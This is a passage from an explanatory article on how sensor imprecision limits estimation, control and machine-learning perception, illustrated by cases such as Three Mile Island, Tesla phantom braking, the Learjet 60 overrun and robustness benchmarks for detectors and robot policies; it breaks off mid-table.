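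| Echo | Bags | Rocks | Best guess | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 42 | 3 | Bag | 3 |
| Medium | 21 | 9 | Bag | 9 |
| Strong | 7 | 18 | Rock | 7 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | | 19 |

The Bayes error rate is 19%. Always guessing "bag" without a radar would be wrong 30% of the time, so the radar helps. But even a program that contains every figure in the table cannot identify the three rocks that return the same weak echo as 42 bags. A more cautious rule that treats medium echoes as rocks would miss 3 rocks instead of 12, but make 31 mistakes in total.

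This limit depends on what the sensor measures. A camera that recorded whether the object fluttered in the wind might separate bags from rocks almost perfectly. On a real road nobody knows the exact proportions, so engineers must estimate the Bayes error rate. If a classifier is wrong 25% of the time, they may not be able to tell whether better software would help or whether the car needs another sensor.

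### Different states, same reading

Even a sensor without noise cannot always determine the true state, because different states can produce the same reading. For example, a perfect photograph of a van parked at the kerb is the same whether or not a child is hidden behind it. If the chance of a child behind the van was one in a thousand before the photograph, it is still one in a thousand afterwards. An image taken a few metres further along may show whether a child is there, but the car may have to decide before it reaches that point.

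A single camera image also does not determine an object's distance. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears $fH/Z$ pixels high. With a focal length $f$ of 1,000 pixels, a 1.8-metre adult at 20 metres is 90 pixels high, and so is a 0.9-metre toddler at 10 metres. Software can usually tell them apart from body proportions or from where the feet meet the road, but those clues fail for a photograph of a person on the back of a bus. A moving camera helps because software can compare images taken from different places, as it does with a stereo camera. The images alone still don't determine the overall scale, since a camera on a toy car in a perfect model town would record the same ones. Software needs another measurement, such as the car's speed, to determine the scale.

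Ambiguity also arises when an instrument measures a proxy, a quantity that normally varies with the one people care about. When a part breaks, which is when the reading matters most, the proxy can stop indicating that quantity correctly.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear fission. Up to this point the plant had responded as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

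A lamp on the control panel showed whether the solenoid, the electromagnet that operated the valve, had power. The lamp went out when the power went off, so it gave a correct reading of the quantity it measured. The operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve had closed. But the lamp would be dark whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so by Bayes' rule it provided no information about which had happened.

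The operators also relied on a second misleading proxy. They judged the amount of cooling water by its level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, because no instrument showed the level in the reactor vessel. As the pressure fell, water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the system was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling the system, so they shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left the pumps running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

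The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, the top of the core became uncovered, and much of the fuel was badly damaged.

Other readings did point to an open valve. One emergency procedure treated a temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) in the pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the temperature reached 285 °F (141 °C). But a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200 °F before the accident, and the shift supervisor attributed the high reading to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the staff had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes the other instruments available to them as inadequate or misleading.

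Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes*, a blog post about failures in software and aircraft, uses the lamp at Three Mile Island to argue that people and automated controllers never have access to a system's true state, only to representations of it. An automatic controller connected to the same circuit would also have registered a closed valve, unless its programmers had told it to check the pipe temperature. Resolving the ambiguity required information from a different instrument.

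### Limits on what a robot can achieve

A controller can sometimes do its job well with a poor estimate of the state, so limits on estimates do not directly limit performance. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculated the best result that any controller, whatever its software and computing power, could achieve with a given sensor. They measure success as a reward between 0 and 1, which for some tasks is the probability of avoiding a crash. Their method extends Fano's inequality, a theorem about how reliably a signal can be identified from a noisy observation.

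1. Find $q$, the highest average reward that the robot could earn by following a fixed plan without its sensor.
2. Calculate $I$, the mutual information between the reading and the state.
3. Compare the real situation with an imaginary one in which the readings are unrelated to the state. No controller can average more than $q$ in the imaginary case. The amount of information $I$ measures how far apart the two cases are, and by the data-processing inequality it also limits how far apart their rewards can be.
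4. The upper bound is the largest average reward $p$ that satisfies

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le I$$

For the obstacle in one of two lanes, a fixed plan succeeds half the time and the sensor provides 0.53 bits. The largest permitted $p$ is 0.9, which is exactly the success rate of a car that trusts the sensor. If the sensor provided no information, the largest permitted $p$ would equal $q$. For tasks with several decisions, the method starts at the last one and works backwards.

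Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on three simulated problems. In the first, a robot stands somewhere on a row of five squares, with a goal on the third and lava on the fifth. It has five time steps and a noisy sensor that reports its position. Moving left once and then right twice leads to the goal from every starting square, so a robot with no sensor can earn an average total reward of 3.425. The method gave an upper bound of 3.5 for a useless sensor, only 2% higher. For better sensors, the bounds were close to the exact optimum, partly because the researchers could choose among several measures of information, and different measures gave the tightest bound at different noise levels.

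In the second problem, a robot has to stay under a falling ball that may drift left or right, so no fixed plan works well. Majumdar and colleagues gave the robot a controller that plans a few steps ahead and uses a Kalman filter to estimate the ball's position. The controller's reward stayed below the upper bound at every noise level and fell as the bound fell. The paper plots the gap between the two but doesn't state its size. With a noiseless sensor, the controller earned more than the upper bound for a sensor with the paper's standard noise level, so no software could do as well with the noisy sensor.

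In the third problem, a robot chooses one of ten paths between six randomly placed pillars, using a depth sensor that measures distance along several rays and sometimes misses a pillar. Neural networks and a simple planner both stayed below the upper bounds on success. With 5 rays, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time, at 95% confidence. A neural network with 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time. This is strong evidence that the difference comes from the 5-ray sensor and that more training would not eliminate it.

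Majumdar and colleagues suggest that such bounds might one day resolve the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone. But their test problems are far simpler than city traffic, and the method needs an accurate mathematical model of the sensor, a finite list of actions, and a short sequence of decisions.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) explains that the older bound also becomes loose where feedback is most useful, because it calculates the information in the readings as if nobody were controlling the system. A position reading is very informative for an uncontrolled car, which could end up anywhere, but adds much less for a well-controlled car that stays near the middle of its lane. The paper therefore derives a bound on the minimum cost that accounts for how good control reduces the information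 the sensor can supply, which in turn limits how good the control can be. On a simple problem with a known solution and moderate sensor noise, this bound was more than 80% of the true minimum. It also gave useful limits for a simulated car following a target, where a bound based on the uncontrolled car gave none.

### Better models and easier tasks

Perception software keeps improving although the sensors stay much the same, and much of the improvement comes from better models and prior knowledge. Suppose engineers could predict nine-tenths of the variance in the cart's movement from the commands to its wheels. The unpredictable part would fall from 1 to 0.1 square metres per step, and the filter's steady error variance would fall from 0.62 to 0.27. This is a large gain, but with the same model and sensors, further processing could not reduce the variance below 0.27. *Finite Reliability Representations*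 (2026) proves that sensor noise can keep performance below that of an ideal controller with perfect readings, even when the decision rule has unlimited capacity. Unpredictable disturbances have a similar effect, because a controller has to choose its command before the next gust of wind arrives.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the average error while making rare cases worse. If 95% of the objects on the road were bags instead of 70%, the Bayes error rate in the radar example would fall from 19% to 5%. Even among strong echoes, there would be about three bags for every rock, so the rule with the fewest mistakes would be to guess "bag" every time and miss every rock. Designers who want to detect more rocks would have to accept more false alarms.

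A more important reply to the theorems is that many tasks need far less than the exact truth. The robot near the lava could reach its goal without any sensor. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a drone can fly safely with a very noisy sensor if one fixed route always avoids the obstacles. Research on control over communication links shows that if a deviation doubles at every step, a controller needs only slightly more than one bit per step to keep it within limits, because each bit can halve the range of possible deviations.

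That result assumes that engineers can choose what the bit describes. *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (2026) points out that results about communication do not carry over directly to sensors, because engineers can program a transmitter to send whatever is most useful to the controller, while a sensor's physical design largely determines what its readings describe. For example, the lamp at Three Mile Island gave operators one bit about a valve's power supply when they needed to know the valve's position.

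## What happens when a controller acts on imprecise readings?

When a controller acts on an error in its readings, it moves the machine, which changes what the sensor measures next. This feedback loop shrinks some errors, while others cause physical errors of the same size.

### How error travels round the loop

The cruise control described earlier sets its acceleration to $0.1 \times (d - 60) + 0.5\,\dot d$, where $d$ is the estimated gap in metres and $\dot d$ is the rate at which it changes. Suppose the radar always reads 3 metres short. The car then drops back to a true gap of 63 metres, where the radar reads 60, and stays there. Feedback has corrected the reading, but the real gap is now off by the radar's error. This is harmless here, but a radar that read 3 metres long would leave the car 3 metres too close.

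Noise mostly affects the rule's second term, which uses $\dot d$. A random error of 1 metre in the gap changes the acceleration by only 0.1 metres per second squared through the first term. But if the software calculates $\dot d$ by subtracting two readings taken a tenth of a second apart, the same noise causes an error of about $\sqrt2/0.1$, or 14 metres per second. That changes the acceleration by 7 metres per second squared, which is close to emergency braking. Radars avoid the problem by measuring the closing speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. Systems that measure only position have to smooth their readings first.

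The filter that smooths the readings and the controller that acts on them have to suit each other. Khan and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that uses a barometer with fluctuating readings to hold a height of 10 metres. If engineers tune either the filter or the controller badly, the drone may keep swinging up and down around that height.

### The separation principle

Estimating the state and choosing the command affect each other, so one might expect engineers to have to design them together. For one important class of systems they do not. The movement and the sensor must follow linear equations, the noise must be Gaussian, and the designers must judge performance by a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The best possible controller then has two parts that engineers can design separately:

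1. a Kalman filter;
2. the control rule that would be best if the state were known exactly, applied to the filter's estimate as if it were the truth.

This is the separation principle. Engineers call the second step certainty equivalence and the whole controller an LQG regulator, for "linear quadratic Gaussian". In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström attribute LQG's popularity partly to its convenient formulas and to the absolute standard it sets for performance. They mention its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models are often available.

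Imprecise sensing limits even the best control, as the wandering cart from the discussion of the Kalman filter shows. The cart's random movements have a variance of 1 square metre per step, and the filter's error has a variance of 0.62 square metres. Suppose a motor moves the cart back towards a mark after every reading, with no penalty for effort. The best command is to move the cart by its estimated distance from the mark, in the opposite direction. At the next step, the cart is off the mark by the filter's error plus a new random movement, which gives a variance of 1.62 square metres. The variance would be 1 with a perfect sensor, and no control rule can remove the extra 0.62 that comes from the filter's error.

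Much real driving does not meet the conditions for separation. A squared-deviation penalty does not capture the harm of a collision, and a certainty-equivalent controller, which treats its estimate as the truth, keeps the same distance whether the estimate is good to 10 centimetres or to 5 metres. Separation also fails when movement improves sensing. A careful driver creeps forward to see past a parked van, but a certainty-equivalent controller never moves just to get a better view.

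### Doyle's counterexample

The separation principle also assumes that the model is right, and it does not guarantee that the controller will tolerate small errors in the model. Engineers measure this tolerance by stability margins. One of these, the gain margin, is the factor by which an actuator's real strength can differ from its assumed strength before the machine starts to swing ever more widely or run away. When sensors measure the entire state exactly, the optimal controller has generous guaranteed margins. Bernhardsson and Åström give the standard figures: the actuators may be half as strong as assumed or any amount stronger, and the loop can tolerate an extra lag of a sixth of an oscillation cycle.

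Engineers had wondered whether any such guarantee survives when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract of three words: "There are none." The proof is an unstable system with two state variables, one actuator and one noisy sensor. If the real actuator is $g$ times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

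$$1-\frac{k_c+k_f-4}{2k_ck_f}\;<\;g\;<\;1+\frac{1}{k_ck_f}$$

Here $k_c$ is the strength of the control rule, which grows as the designers penalise deviations more heavily, and $k_f$ is the strength of the filter's corrections, which grows as the designers assume larger disturbances. Both are always above 4. Even when both are near 4, an actuator 6.25% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. When both are 10, 1% is enough, and larger values shrink the margin towards zero. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of every command, so a wrong actuator strength makes the estimate wrong, and the controller then acts on that estimate.

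Many LQG regulators have ample margins, but optimality does not guarantee them, so designers have to test each one. Doyle suggested making the filter deliberately less than optimal by adding fictitious noise to its model. In his example, very large fictitious disturbances at the actuator restore almost all of the margin. The filter then follows the readings more closely, however, and passes on more of their noise.

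### What smoothing costs in delay

Exponential smoothing is one of the simplest ways to reduce noise. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the latest reading $z_t$ and the previous estimate:

$$s_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)s_{t-1}$$

With independent noise, the variance falls to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of its original value. When the true value rises or falls steadily, however, the estimate lags it by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ readings. Consider a car that approaches a stationary lorry at 30 metres per second, with ten distance readings per second and a noise of 1 metre:

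| Weight $\alpha$ | Variance left | Noise left (m) | Lag (readings) | Error from lag (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.58 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.33 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.23 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.16 | 19 | 57 |

A weight of 0.1 removes about 95% of the variance, but the software then places the lorry 27 metres farther away than it is. That error is far worse than the sensor's original error of one metre. The same filter would work very well for room temperature, which hardly changes in 0.9 seconds.

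A filter that estimates speed as well as position does not lag when the approach is steady, but it does when the speed changes. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the filter takes 0.9 seconds to register it, the gap has by then shrunk by 2.4 metres and is closing at 5.4 metres per second. A filter that responds faster to real braking also responds more to noise that looks like braking.

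Delay can also make a stable loop unstable. Suppose a drone corrects its height at 2 metres per second for each metre of error. With instant readings, it approaches the target height smoothly. If the readings are more than about 0.79 seconds old, it is still moving when it reaches the target, and each swing is larger than the last. This kind of loop is stable only if the gain (here, 2 per second) times the delay is less than $\pi/2$. Engineers who accept more delay to reduce noise therefore have to lower the gain, which makes the drone slower to correct for a gust of wind.

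### Where to set the threshold

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to brake for an obstacle. The software scores the evidence for an obstacle and brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 when the road is clear and on 3 when there is an obstacle, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces some false alarms (braking for nothing) and some misses (failing to brake for an obstacle).

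| Threshold | False alarms, share of clear moments | Misses, share of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

Choosing a threshold is harder than it appears from the table because obstacles are rare. If one decision in 1,000 involves an obstacle, then 100,000 decisions with the middle threshold produce about 6,700 false alarms and 7 misses. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts the false alarms to about 620 but increases the misses to 31, and nine out of ten brakings are still false alarms.

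The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If $p$ is the share of decisions that involve an obstacle, and a miss costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest average cost is

$$t=1.5+\tfrac13\ln\frac{1-p}{p\,c}$$

If one decision in 1,000 involves an obstacle, this gives 1.5 when a miss is 1,000 times as bad and 2.5 when it is 50 times as bad. The value of $c$ is a judgement about safety and cannot be derived from the mathematics.

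Only better information reduces both kinds of mistake. If the noise were half as large, a threshold midway between the curves would give an error rate of 0.13% for each kind. Averaging four independent scores would halve the noise, but at ten scores per second the car would have to wait another 0.3 seconds and would travel 9 metres in that time.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas

Tesla drivers have reported cars braking on the motorway for no visible reason, which looks like the false-alarm side of this trade-off. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into this "phantom braking", as owners called it, on 16 February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) lists 354 complaints in nine months and an estimated 416,000 vehicles under investigation. The investigation eventually covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022.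 NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 and, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported, announced the closure on 2 July.

By then the regulator had 1,182 complaints of its own and 25,731 reports from Tesla, according to the closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). None involved a crash or an injury. Typically, a car using adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance features slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within 1 to 3 seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many cases happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. The investigation did not cover emergency braking, a separate system that sounds a warning.

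Some of Tesla's data were consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This and the shadows suggest that the software mistook harmless patterns for obstacles, but NHTSA did not establish a cause. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the braking. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaint numbers are a rough measure because they also rose with publicity about the investigation and a recall, but a fall this large is hard to explain by publicity alone.

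NHTSA closed the case because incidents had become rare and the demonstrated hazard was low. The cars stayed in their lanes, did not stop, and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a collision. A simple calculation supports this for ordinary traffic. If a car slows by 15 mph over 2 seconds and the driver behind does not react, the gap between them shrinks by about 7 metres. A normal gap is perhaps 60 metres, though a tailgater would have much less room. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

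The case is limited evidence about automation. Drivers typically ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, so the clean record reflects what both the car and the driver did. The closing document also contains no figures on missed obstacles, so nobody can tell from the fall in complaints whether Tesla improved the perception software or only raised a threshold.

### Safety margins

If engineers know the largest error a sensor can make, they can build it into the control rule. Suppose a car must always brake when the gap is below 20 metres, and its radar is never wrong by more than 1 metre. A rule that brakes at any reading below 21 metres is safe, because a true gap under 20 can never produce a reading of 21 or more. The rule also causes some unnecessary braking, since a true gap of just under 22 metres can read as less than 21. Each metre of possible error widens the zone of unnecessary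 braking by 2 metres. Speed errors also need a margin, because they affect the calculated stopping distance. At a measured speed of 30 metres per second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car should need 75 metres to stop, but if its true speed is 31, it needs about 80.

In a large program with many rules, working out every such change by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. eeNews Europe's *Transforming uncertain control systems* describes an automated method from Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the University of Waterloo in Canada. The method starts from a mathematical model of a controller that is safe with perfect readings. It adds the difference between true and perceived values to the model but leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged, so the controller may now be unsafe. It then changes the behaviour to be safe for every error within the stated bound.

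The method also produces a formula for how much error the controller can tolerate. A car 1.9 metres wide has 25 centimetres to spare on each side of a garage entrance 2.4 metres wide. If the measurement of its sideways position may be off by more than that, no control rule can guarantee that the car will enter without hitting the sides. Developers can use such a formula to choose a sensor from a catalogue before they build anything. eeNews Europe reports that the researchers had not yet extended the method to software that misclassifies objects.

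The guarantee holds only while sensor error stays within the assumed bound, and normally distributed noise has no maximum. Engineers often set the bound at three standard deviations, which such noise exceeds 0.27% of the time, or about 97 times an hour at ten independent readings per second. Widening the bound makes violations rarer but the machine's behavior more conservative.

### Caution and noise in a simulated rescue

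*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of search-and-rescue robots, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a safety margin. A single robot had 300 steps to find 12 victims in a building of rooms and corridors, laid out on a grid of 35 by 35 squares, with two fires at the start. On dangerous ground, the robot could slip one square in a random direction. The study compared three controllers that plan several steps ahead, using the same 500 maps for each. The first ignored slipping. The second used a fixed margin, rejecting any square from which a slip could end in a wall, a victim or a fire. The third applied this margin only where its readings indicated that a slip was possible.

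| Controller | Found all victims | Found all victims without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed margin | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Adaptive margin | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The robot with the fixed margin hit no walls or victims, but it ran out of time in almost two-thirds of the runs because it would not enter narrow passages. The adaptive margin avoided the same collisions and ran out of time much less often. But the adaptive controller has to measure how dangerous the ground is, so the researchers added random error to that measurement and ran the controller on 250 maps at each noise level. On the measurement scale, safe ground is 0, moderately dangerous ground is 0.6 and the worst ground is 1.

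| Largest possible error | Found all victims | Runs that hit a wall or victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 0 of 250 |
| 0.1 | 84.8% | 0 of 250 |
| 0.2 | 78.8% | 0 of 250 |
| 0.4 | 76.8% | 9 of 250 (3.6%) |

Dimša and colleagues suggest that the collisions occurred because the controller underestimated the danger and switched off the margin where it was needed. With an error of 0.4, moderately dangerous ground can give a reading of 0.2. They do not treat the small rise in completion at a noise level of 0.1 as a benefit of noise. Even at the highest noise level, the adaptive controller found all the victims far more often than the fixed margin did with perfect readings (39.2% on these maps).

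Zero collisions in 250 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 1%. The test also covers only one kind of imprecision, because the simulated robot knew its own position exactly and detected walls, victims and fires without error whenever they were in view.

The margins did not prevent contact with fire, which the noise study counted separately. In the 500-map comparison, the fixed margin led to more fire collisions than no margin. A possible explanation, which the researchers did not verify, is that a robot whose square caught fire stayed there because it rejected safe escape moves when a slip might have carried it back.

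### The Learjet 60 accident

On the night of 19 September 2008, a Learjet 60 business jet with six people aboard ran off the runway at Columbia, South Carolina. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how protective logic designed to prevent one danger contributed to the accident by creating another.

Thrust reversers are doors that swing open at the back of a jet engine and direct its thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. If they opened in flight, the pilots could lose control. The Learjet's logic therefore closed them automatically unless sensors on the landing gear, called squat switches, indicated that the wheels were carrying weight.

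The aircraft's tyres had far too little air. The first one failed less than 2 seconds after the first officer announced V1, the speed beyond which pilots should normally continue a takeoff. The captain decided to stop and opened the reversers, and the aircraft began to slow. About 10 seconds after the first tyre failed, the system switched to its "air" mode because tyre fragments had damaged the landing-gear sensors or their wiring, and the reverser doors closed.

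The cockpit levers stayed at full reverse. The same sensors measured the lever angle for forward and reverse thrust, so the engine computers now treated the setting as a command for forward thrust at close to takeoff power. The aircraft was travelling at 123 knots (228 km/h) with about 2,500 feet (760 metres) of runway left. It accelerated for several seconds before the first officer called out to shut the engines off. It was still travelling at more than 100 knots when it passed the end of the safety area beyond the runway, and it crossed a road and hit an embankment. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died.

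The NTSB named the poorly maintained tyres and the decision to stop after V1 as the probable cause, and the design of the reverser system as a contributing factor. The investigators could not determine whether the aircraft would have stopped in time without the forward thrust, because nobody could calculate how well it would have braked on four burst tyres. But they concluded that the thrust made the overrun much faster and the accident more severe.

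Closing the doors when the ground signal was lost would have been right in the air but was wrong on the runway, and the system could not determine from the damaged sensors which case applied. The logic also let the engines speed up. If it had kept them at idle, the aircraft would have left the runway more slowly, and in flight the pilots could have restored power themselves.

Learjet had already added wheel speed to the system as a second sign that the aircraft was on the ground, after a 2001 landing accident in which a collision with deer damaged a squat switch. The jet at Columbia had this modification, but the wheel-speed signal took effect only after the squat switches had been in air mode for at least 2 minutes, so it protected landings but not takeoffs.

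The pilots had little chance to diagnose the fault. The only lasting sign of trouble on the panel was that the lights for open reversers had gone out. To correct the fault, they had to push the reverse levers back to their closed position, which NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009) calls counterintuitive for someone trying to stop with maximum reverse thrust. The board asked for levers that move back when the doors close, and for a clear visual or audible cue, so that the controls would no longer indicate reverse thrust while the engines pushed the aircraft forwards.

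## How does imprecise sensor data affect machine-learning systems?

Engineers wrote the Learjet's reverser logic by hand, so investigators could read the rule that failed. In machine learning, a training program produces the rule. It adjusts the numbers inside a model, often a neural network with millions of them, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Most software that finds pedestrians in camera images is built this way. Sensor error can distort the rule during training, and in use it can give a good rule inputs unlike the training examples.

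### Noisy inputs in training

Suppose the heating controller of a greenhouse learns from past records how much extra power the greenhouse needs for each degree that the outdoor temperature falls. The true figure is 2 kilowatts. The outdoor temperature has a variance of 4 square degrees, and the thermometer's noise has a variance of 1. The usual method fits a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of the readings and the power (how strongly they vary together) divided by the variance of the readings. Random noise adds nothing to the covariance on average, but it does add to the variance, so the slope comes out too small:

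$$\text{fitted slope}=\text{true slope}\times\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}=2\times\frac{4}{4+1}=1.6$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true temperature and $\sigma_e^2$ that of the noise. The fitted slope is 80% of the true one. More records do not correct this bias, because they only bring the estimate closer to 1.6.

As long as the controller keeps the same thermometer, 1.6 is the best slope to use, since part of every unusual reading is noise. (A Kalman filter with the same two variances would give the reading a weight of 0.8 for the same reason.) But a learned rule is fitted to the sensor that supplied its training data as well as to the world, so 1.6 is no longer the best slope if the thermometer's accuracy changes. With an exact thermometer, the controller would supply 8 extra kilowatts on a day 5 degrees colder than average, when the greenhouse needs 10. With a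 worn thermometer whose noise variance had risen to 4, the best slope would be 1.0, and a controller still using 1.6 would overreact to noise.

### Wrong labels

Systems that sort things into categories usually learn from labelled examples, such as images that people have marked "pedestrian" or "cyclist". In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out that labellers make mistakes and some images are ambiguous, yet training often ignores uncertainty in both inputs and labels.

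Random labelling mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If labellers confuse pedestrians and cyclists at random in 10% of images, a clear picture of a pedestrian gets the right label nine times out of ten. A network with enough examples will still choose "pedestrian", though with less confidence. But if labellers always mark children on scooters as cyclists, the network learns to do the same. This error will not lower its test score if the same people labelled the test images.

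Even random labelling mistakes can corrupt much of the training data for a rare category. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 plastic bags and 1,000 rocks, and labellers mistake 1% of each for the other. They then label 990 rocks and 1,000 bags as rocks, so just over half of the "rock" examples show bags.

### Labellers who are unsure

People can also be unsure without being wrong, for example when a bird's tail is hidden behind a branch. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Raman and colleagues tested how such doubt affects models that accept human corrections. To identify a bird, these models first estimate features such as wing colour and beak shape, then derive the species from them. If a person corrects a feature, the model recalculates the species, typically treating the correction as certain.

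The researchers first simulated doubt using images of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Models trained only on labels without doubt benefited much less from corrections when the corrections included even slight doubt. Including some doubt in the training labels restored part of the benefit, but too much made the models worse.

The researchers then recruited 89 people online to describe 28 features in each of two bird pictures. Participants gave a probability for each answer they thought plausible, perhaps 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one, which produced 4,984 judgements. Most participants gave reasonable probabilities, but a few were far off. On average, participants set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Some of their answers corrected a wrong identification, while others made a right one wrong. Models trained on uncertain labels handled these answers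 better, but not fully. The University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?*, a news article about the study, adds that human involvement lowered the overall performance of the combined systems.

The test was hard because the participants came from a general recruitment site and several versions of the models had already got about half of the pictures wrong. An older set of labels for the same birds presented a more ordinary difficulty. Its labellers could only mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", so Collins and colleagues had to choose a number for "probably". Different choices sometimes changed the models' accuracy dramatically.

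### Why accurate networks fail on changed images

A network that learned from clean data can fail in use because training rewards any pattern that separates the categories in the examples. Suppose two independent cues distinguish dogs from cats. In sharp photographs, fur texture indicates the right animal 99% of the time and the outline 90% of the time. The best rule for these photographs is to follow the texture whenever the two disagree, which gives 99% accuracy. If blur makes the texture no better than chance, the same rule's accuracy drops to 50%. The Bayes error rate does not explain this failure, because the outline alone would still give 90% accuracy on the blurred images.

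Blur is one example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C, a standard test for such shifts. They added 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur and fog, to photographs from the well-known ImageNet collection, at five strengths each. Researchers train a network on the clean photographs and test it on the damaged ones.

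Later tests apply the same idea to object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. Their usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects, places them more exactly and raises fewer false alarms. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), an older detector called Faster R-CNN scored 37.6 on clean everyday photographs and 17.5 on damaged ones. A newer one, YOLOv8s, scored higher on both, at 46.1 and 25.5, but also lost about 20 points. The paper's training method raised the scores on damaged images by only 0.5 to 2.2 points.

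A network's design also affects how well it handles degraded images. *Robust Onion* (2026) found that larger detectors generally withstood blur and pixelation better, and that robustness depended mainly on the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Further training on clean images helped one detector and hardly changed another.

### Cameras and lidar on the road

Detectors for self-driving cars show similar losses. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on 6,019 recorded moments of city driving in Boston and Singapore. They blurred parts of the camera images to match real dirt patterns and deleted lidar measurement points to imitate bad weather. They did not retrain the detector.

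| Sensors in use | Disturbance | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirty camera | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Lidar | Heavy loss of lidar points | 64.7 | 34.1 |
| Camera and lidar | Dirty camera | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| Camera and lidar | Loss of lidar points | 68.5 | 50.1 |

The combined detector depends mostly on lidar, and in some designs almost entirely. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Zuo removed the lidar data, and the scores of standard combined detectors fell to 0.0 although the cameras still worked. Those networks had learned to interpret camera images together with lidar data. The researchers added a separate path for camera images, and withheld lidar data from a quarter of the training examples and camera images from another quarter. The best resulting detector scored 34.7 without lidar. With both sensors working, accuracy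 did not fall and in some cases rose, by up to 1.4 points.

These tests simulate damage because recordings of severe weather are scarce. The simulations are rough. For instance, Kumar and colleagues deleted lidar points evenly at all distances, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Results also vary widely with the kind of damage. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that camera-only detectors scored 20 to 25 in simulated rain but 5 to 6 in simulated snow. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) found that faults in the sensor itself, such as missing echoes or interference from another lidar, were particularly hard to handle for software that labels every point in a lidar scan.

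### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", directly into movements of a robot arm, whereas a detector only reports what is there. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models in simulation, and most succeeded in more than 85% of the standard tasks. It then changed one test condition at a time. The table gives success rates for two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the camera on the robot's wrist.

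| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
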